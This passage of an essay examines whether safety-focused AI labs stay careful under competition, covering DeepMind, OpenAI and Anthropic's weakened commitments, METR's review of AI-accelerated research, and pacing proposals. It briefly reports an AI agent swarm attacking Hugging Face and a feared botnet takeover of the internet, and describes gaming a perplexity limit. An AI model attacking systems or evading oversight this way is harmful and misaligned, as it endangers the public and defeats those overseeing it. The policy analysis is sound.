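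Rotblat later came to think that the threat of retaliation would not have deterred Hitler, so his argument for joining had been weak even while the danger from Germany seemed real. His departure also had little effect on anyone else at the time, because he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving out of worry for his wife, who was in Poland. Coxon and Zarkesh, by contrast, could explain publicly why they had left, and Coxon's colleagues could publicly agree with him.

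AI researchers are unlikely to get as clear a test of their reasons as Rotblat did, because their rivals won't all give up and there will usually be another country or company to point to. But Rotblat had joined because of one particular danger, so he could recognize when it had passed. Someone who joins an AI company because "others are less careful" hasn't said which rival they mean or what would count as that rival becoming careful enough. They could specify both before they start, while they have no shares and no colleagues to disappoint.

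## What safety-minded companies did as competition rose

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have the best claim to have entered AI out of concern for safety. Unlike Rotblat, whose only rival gave up, they have faced more rivals almost every year. All three made promises while the competition was weak or distant, and their records since then are the most direct evidence on whether a careful developer stays careful as competition grows.

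A company's promises give outsiders something fixed to compare with its later conduct, but they are an imperfect measure of how careful it is. A company can drop a promise and behave as well as before, or keep the wording and no longer intend to follow it.

### DeepMind and its owner

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014. According to press reports, they did so on the conditions that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee it. Neither side published the terms. In 2019 The Economist's *1843* magazine reported that a legal agreement gave the board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

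Hassabis seems to have given up money to get these conditions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that AI companies always break safety promises when keeping them would require a big sacrifice. The one exception Yudkowsky could recall was Hassabis, who turned down higher offers to get the ethics board. In Yudkowsky's view, Google then broke its side of the bargain.

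DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google had covered hundreds of millions of pounds of DeepMind's losses and had little reason to give up control. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, to speed up its progress.

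The military condition also weakened. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead in AI.

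None of this shows that Hassabis came to care less about safety. In the same period, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which DeepMind didn't have when it was independent. But the founders had given Google the power to decide, so the promises lasted only as long as Google wanted to keep them. This matters for the participation argument because, on decisions the owner makes, a careful team inside a less careful company may be no better than a team that has stopped being careful.

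### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid that problem by having no owner. They announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its charter, published in April 2018, promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggested that this might apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

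The promise in OpenAI's charter would end a race between two careful developers. But it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI. By late 2026, Anthropic looked like the sort of project the charter described, yet the two companies were competing harder than ever. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic on safety grounds, and many people at both companies thought that decisive AI might be only a few years away.

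OpenAI changed its structure because its work cost more than donors would pay. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investment, with the first investors' profits capped at 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board kept control, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned with a mostly new board. The board never gave a specific safety reason, so the episode wasn't a clear case of safety conflicting with profit. But it showed that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive has little effect if staff and investors can go elsewhere.

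In December 2024, OpenAI said that investors, at the scale it now needed, wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Since October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It no longer has a cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, started with about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

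In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligence. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It says it would also keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

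Those conditions are sensible, and a developer that only wanted to reduce harm might write the same clause. But a careless rival can now lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards, as long as they stay slightly stronger than the rival's. If several companies adopt such a clause, each adjustment can justify the next, much as in the race model where a leader gives up its precautions in small steps.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

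The first important promise attributed to Anthropic was that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, though the company may never have promised this. Mowshowitz says he had that impression, and a fellow critic, Ruben Bloom, says employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to it. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz complains that people had made major life decisions based on the earlier understanding, and that Anthropic did nothing to correct it.

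In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one before. It promised in writing to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models got ahead of its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. When a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would stop, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment.

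For a while, Anthropic's safety policy did constrain it somewhat. Anthropic says that to meet the third safety level, it had to develop increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. It did this alone and at a cost it calls reasonable. This is evidence for the fifth premise, but only when the costs are moderate.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the old policy had always been conditional in principle, and they fault Anthropic for not correcting the many people who thought otherwise.

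Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of changes since 2023, so readers can see which way the policy has moved.

| Version | Date | A notable change | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months of accumulated improvements, not every three | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more commitment to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Looser |
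| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more commitment to pause; new public risk reports and safety goals | Mostly looser, but more open |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it | A clarification |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Independent trustees must approve outside reviewers and can request reviews | Tighter |
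| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all those with regular clearance | Looser |

Anthropic gives reasons for each change, and some are good. For example, it found that assessing models every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. But before 2026, the changes most relevant to a pause all loosened the policy, and version 2.2 relaxed the security standard the same month Anthropic first had to meet it.

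### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, divides the old commitments into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second covers what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it will promote the second list but "cannot commit" to following it alone.

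Its reasoning is the participation argument applied to a pause. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could make the world less safe. The document adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the commitment before keeping it had become ruinous, because it expected that to happen.

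Anthropic had reasons besides competition for changing its policy. The old policy relied on tests to show when a model had become dangerous, but Anthropic found that its models often came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. In biology, for example, it says that models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial was still inconclusive. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the highest safeguards may be more than any company can achieve, since a RAND report describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

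Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the competitive reason more bluntly, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that this was a U-turn. Semafor notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

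An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving its competitors. In it, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could dramatically speed up the work of a large, first-rate research team.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
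| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's commitments to delay cover a race it is clearly winning and one in which everybody is careful, but not the one people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, the policy now relies on Anthropic's judgment. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

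Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and then warmed to it. They point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might lower if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. That makes it more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. But they had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could hurt the company badly. They prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also think that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

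Mowshowitz agrees that honesty was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he argues that people had relied on the commitment, and that Anthropic made future agreements between companies harder by showing how little such a commitment could mean. The academic Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh added that the company and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules.

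Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks the new policy is better, answered several of these complaints and conceded some of them. He said that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment and included himself in that criticism. He also said that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. For about a year, then, insiders had better reason than outsiders to doubt that the promise would last.

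Anthropic's leaders may still have been sincere. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had never treated the policy as binding in the way some colleagues did, and a company that learns its rules were badly designed should change them. But a promise to pause was supposed to hold even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before ever having to act on it.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

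One of the policy's conditions, on AI that speeds up AI research, soon mattered. Anthropic has long treated such AI as a special danger because progress could then outpace every other precaution. In the July version, Anthropic says it will consider this threshold crossed if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise see, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. At that rate, two years' progress would take one year. If better methods and more computing power make training nine times more effective in a normal year, they would make it 81 times more effective in a year at twice the usual rate.

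According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. It was less definite in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speed-up was more than twofold. The evaluator METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

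METR had seen the private version because Anthropic gave it access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They took no payment. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

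The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it had stronger evidence, but disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers go faster.

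In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold by the time of the August report, which implied that they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for it, went further and said the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

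On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". By then it had to tell investors about material risks, METR's findings were already public, and its shares began trading nine days later, so the statement is weaker evidence of candour than it would have been in August. It is still some evidence, because a company determined to avoid the threshold could have argued for months about such an uncertain number.

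Version 3.0 greatly changed what Anthropic commits to do if a model dramatically accelerates AI research. Under the 2025 policy, such a model would have required security strong enough to keep its weights from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. That level of security is now a recommendation for the industry. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models more systematically, and publish the results for outside review.

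The appendix might still require a delay, but only if clear evidence showed that no competitor would soon have a similar model. OpenAI was training a much more powerful system of its own, so Anthropic could hardly be sure of that. The old promise might have forced Anthropic to make an expensive choice in November 2026, while the new policy let it decide how much to slow down.

### Who can overrule the company

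Critics have long complained that too few people can stop Anthropic from changing its mind. Independent trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose some of the company's directors. Before the stock market listing, critics argued that outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had in practice, partly because that power depended on an unpublished agreement with investors. Mowshowitz sees little reason to rely on the trust, given its composition and Anthropic's past actions, though he would rather have it than not.

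The published rules support part of this criticism. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This requirement is well chosen because it adds a check when the company relies most on the participation argument. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its approval.

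Outside reviewers can embarrass the company but can't overrule it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about using the models, which METR thought was too small and too vague to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

Governments have had less access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked for an unredacted copy of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote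 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Byrne (2026), in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety. The request is awkward for Anthropic. A careful developer should hesitate to publish methods that might speed up its rivals, but giving a committee a confidential copy carries much less of that risk.

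### Where Anthropic accepted a cost

Some of Anthropic's choices fit poorly with the idea that competition has made it less careful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger of the two companies, and he declined both. Dubach thinks Amodei could have given up nothing greater to show his sincerity. That may be true, but Amodei distrusted OpenAI and already ran a fast-growing rival, so he had other reasons to refuse.

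The dispute with the US military is stronger evidence. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million, tried to renegotiate those limits. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which also threatened its business with other military suppliers. On 26 March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

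Anthropic's refusal came to a head in the same week that it gave up the promise to pause, so it is hard to say the company simply became more or less careful. It kept refusing two specific uses of its models, at some cost, but loosened a general commitment about how fast to build them. Competition may explain the difference. Losing one customer, even a very large one, doesn't stop a company from training the best model, but a long pause might.

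Predictably, the refusal also did not stop the department from turning to a competitor. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar restrictions. Anthropic's stand may have helped to set a standard if those restrictions hold. Otherwise, the military will have got what it wanted from OpenAI instead.

Letting METR investigate was another sacrifice Anthropic made voluntarily. METR called its access unprecedented, and the investigation contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August. A year earlier, before any version of its policy required outside review, Anthropic had also shared unredacted drafts with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A company concerned only with its reputation would have picked a friendlier reviewer or a narrower question.

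Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Several outlets confirmed the announcement, including the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". His statement is the only source for the original November date. The delay applies to training, not to the release of a finished model.

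Anthropic delayed its next Claude model and used the time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will now wait 14 days before letting a new model help improve future ones.

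The delay is modest beside the acceleration METR found. If all of Anthropic's progress had stopped for six weeks, which it didn't, and then resumed at twice the old rate, the company would still have made as much progress in a year as it previously made in 92 weeks. The delay also didn't obviously cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But the company couldn't have been sure of that beforehand, and it took the risk less than two weeks after a record stock market listing that raised $81 billion.

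After version 3.0 came out, Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The six-week pause probably doesn't meet that standard, but it was more than the new policy clearly required, and it came when Anthropic had said research was about to speed up further. A company that had stopped caring about safety would have had no reason to pause, except for good publicity.

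### How much three companies can show

All three companies weakened at least one important promise while competition was growing. This supports the critics, but less strongly than it might seem. If only 37% of careful companies ever did this, three companies choosing independently would all do it about 5% of the time. These companies' choices were not independent, which makes a shared outcome more likely. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and all three companies have hired from each other and responded to the same rivals.

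There is also no comparison group, since no careful company has spent a decade building frontier AI without competitors. As competition rose, the companies also grew, needed far more money, and found some of their early rules unworkable. Any of these could have led them to change their promises even without competition. Their stated reasons are slight evidence that competition played a part. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each cited it in public, and they had no obvious motive to invent it, though it is a more flattering explanation than greed.

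Broken promises also get more press coverage than a safeguard that a company quietly keeps for three years, so the public record may overstate how often companies break their promises. But many promises have never been tested, so they aren't evidence that companies keep their promises under pressure.

The participation argument holds only if careful companies remain safer than the ones that would replace them. This is a lower standard than keeping every promise, and the evidence on it is more favourable. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight AI companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies all got around a D. On planning for the dangers of superhuman AI, none of the eight did better than a D. The institute campaigns for slower development and chose its own criteria, but it had no reason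 to favour the three companies with the highest grades.

The careful companies seem to have kept part of their advantage over less careful ones, mostly in testing, openness and protections they can afford. The gap is much smaller in whether they would stop, which matters most if the pessimists are right. The gap could narrow further where laws now require safety frameworks, because less careful companies there have to do some of what Anthropic once did voluntarily. That makes everyone safer, but a careful company then has to do more than the law requires for its presence to still make a difference.

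## Ways to hold a developer to its purpose

If competition weakens even sincere companies' commitment to their purpose, outsiders can't rely on their intentions. People who still favour taking part can reply that something else should keep a developer careful, such as a board, an inspector or a law. These safeguards differ in who can undo them and how well they work when rivals don't adopt them. They range from the weakest, which one person can set up alone, to the strongest, which need several governments to agree.

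### What one person can promise

A researcher can decide before taking a job what would make them leave it. Carlsmith did some of this when he joined Anthropic. He agreed with the company in advance that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also hoped that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he would admit it and leave.

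He published these conditions, which makes them harder to forget, but he is the only judge of when they apply. A stronger exit condition would name an event that other people can see, such as the company training a new model over its evaluators' objections. Even then, one resignation has little effect on a company that can hire a replacement, and none on its rivals.

If Anthropic ever has to drop out of the race, Carlsmith imagines it turning to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so against "all the commercial and institutional momentum". His essay doesn't specify what conditions would make dropping out a good idea, and one reader asked him about this. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't specify them either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if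 we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The company's exit therefore depends on the people with the most to lose from it changing their minds.

### Directors, trustees and shareholders

A corporate structure can stay in place after one person changes their mind. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, a legal status that protects directors who want to be careful but does little to compel those who don't. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. The people an unsafe model would endanger can't, and shareholders can vote to give up the status.

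The Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further, because its trustees choose directors and have no financial stake in the company. A reader of Carlsmith's essay understood that the trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024, which would stop investors from simply dismissing Amodei for being too cautious. But the reader added that a supermajority of voting shareholders might be able to amend the trust, then replace the board and dismiss him. A reader's comment is weak evidence about a legal document, but this reader was right to focus on who holds the votes.

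The stock market listing in November 2026 makes that question more pressing. As early investors and staff sell, their shares can pass to people who never cared about the company's mission. Managers also now see the share price every day. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the shares fell below their offer price of $83 within weeks of the debut, though they rose on news of the training delay, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution. However well the trust works, it binds only Anthropic, and if the trustees slow the company down, it will still have rivals that nobody is slowing.

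### Promises that depend on what rivals do

After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, most of its remaining commitments depended on what its competitors did. A company is more likely to keep a conditional promise because it never has to give up its position for nothing. But a single careless rival can release everyone from the promise. Conditional promises work better if companies make them to each other and somebody punishes those who break them.

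*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds voluntary promises to a race game in which two teams play Safe or Unsafe. Before the race, each team can offer to play Safe throughout, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A team that refuses may take risks without penalty. If a team commits and then plays Unsafe, its partner or an outside institution such as the European Union imposes a sanction that slows it down.

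Suppose Unsafe is one and a half times as fast as Safe and carries a 60% risk of losing everything. With the prize still 1, two Safe teams earn 0.5 each per unit of time, two Unsafe teams earn 0.3 each, and an Unsafe team facing a Safe one earns 0.6. These figures leave out the small cost of making a commitment.

Now add a conditional team, which plays Safe if its rival commits and Unsafe if its rival refuses:

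| | Against a conditional team | Against a team that refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A conditional team earns | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A team that refuses earns | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The conditional team never does worse than the team that refuses, and it does better whenever it meets another conditional team, so other teams have a reason to copy it.

That leaves the team that commits and then cheats, which would earn 0.6 if nobody punished it. In one case Han and colleagues studied, a sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If the partner gives up 0.3 of its own speed to punish the cheat, it still wins, at 0.7. If the partner has to give up a full 1, it stops and the cheat wins, but so slowly that it earns only 0.2, less than it would have earned by refusing honestly. With an outside enforcer, the partner would not have to give up any speed.

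Han and colleagues found that commitments backed by either kind of sanction led to socially beneficial outcomes in every type of short race they considered. When the danger was high enough that all the teams would be better off playing Safe, but not high enough to make them do so, commitments worked significantly better than punishment alone. When the danger was low, punishing all risk-taking left the teams worse off, whereas a system of commitments let them decline to commit.

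The freedom to decline looks much worse once people outside the race are also at risk. The conditional team responds to a reckless rival by becoming reckless itself, which protects its share of the prize but exposes everyone else to two dangerous developers instead of one. None of this works unless a team can detect when its partner has cheated.

### Evaluators inside the company

The first step in the plan that Amodei published in September 2026 is meant to detect cheats. Two developments had persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing far faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

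He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the danger from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The embedded evaluators in his plan would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. The plan's other two steps are agreement among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments.

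Amodei's precedent for the evaluators is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks this precedent counts against Amodei, because bank supervisors are there by order of a government that can impose enormous fines. He expects the industry to capture its evaluators if they don't have that power behind them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from people invested in the company, and if they earn a fifth as much for analysing the same data, they'll eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR is understaffed, isn't meaningfully independent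 and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

METR's November investigation partly answers this criticism, since METR worked unpaid and contradicted its host, Anthropic. Arthur Andersen's auditors did nothing like that with Enron. But Anthropic's redactions support the complaint about authority. An evaluator the company can dismiss may still be honest, but one honest report doesn't tell us how METR will behave after five years of working there.

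Amodei is closer than Karpf suggests to Karpf's central point, that voluntary monitoring isn't enough. Karpf writes that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself, but the September essay had already called for governments to require evaluators at other companies. In November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Until a law requires evaluators, though, a company that refuses them risks only embarrassment.

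### Can companies agree on a speed?

An agreement between companies could bind several developers at once without waiting for a legislature. In September 2026, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged frontier companies to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that all frontier developers should pause certain research and development if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

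Antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between developers, because competitors who agree to hold back their products are doing what cartels do, and good motives may not excuse them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". His opponents suspect that safety is a pretext, and the Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens by demanding that the companies stop pretending the law must give way "so you can form a cartel".

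In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes shared limits, based on pretraining loss, that companies could adopt individually (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token, or fragment of text, from those before it. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in that text. Perplexity is the same measure with the logarithm undone. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

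Lower loss means a stronger model, so Pachocki proposes that all developers commit to keeping their models' loss above a set limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from them that the logarithm of perplexity has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Models could therefore reach a limit soon after it was set.

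However, the measure leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. If he is right, a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

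A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would notice a trick that crude, but perhaps not a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance suddenly when somebody lifted or broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would provide more time now and later versions could fix these weaknesses. They would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

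Zarkesh had doubted that Anthropic could accept a pacing rule that put it at a disadvantage, but its first response was better than he might have feared. Twelve days after Pachocki's article, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks that a complete scheme would have to address. One worry, Lorica recounts, is that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. That objection is sound, but it postpones any decision. Neither company has yet promised to stop at a particular number, and if one did, it could withdraw the promise as easily as Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause.

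### Law

A law differs from all of these because the developer can't repeal it, and because it binds rivals who never wanted it. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it was time to go beyond transparency laws, such as those Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft before they can carry passengers. In November he proposed legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

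1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed.
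5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that states could go further than the federal law.

The waiting period is the most novel element. If each generation of models must wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would allow between four and six. Today a company might hardly notice the limit, because building a frontier model takes months anyway, but it would matter a great deal if AI could design and train its own successor in a week.

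Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times takes the gap between that and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of pressure from investors. The participation argument also predicts roughly this gap for a company that would accept a long delay if everyone else had to, but only a short one if it acted alone.

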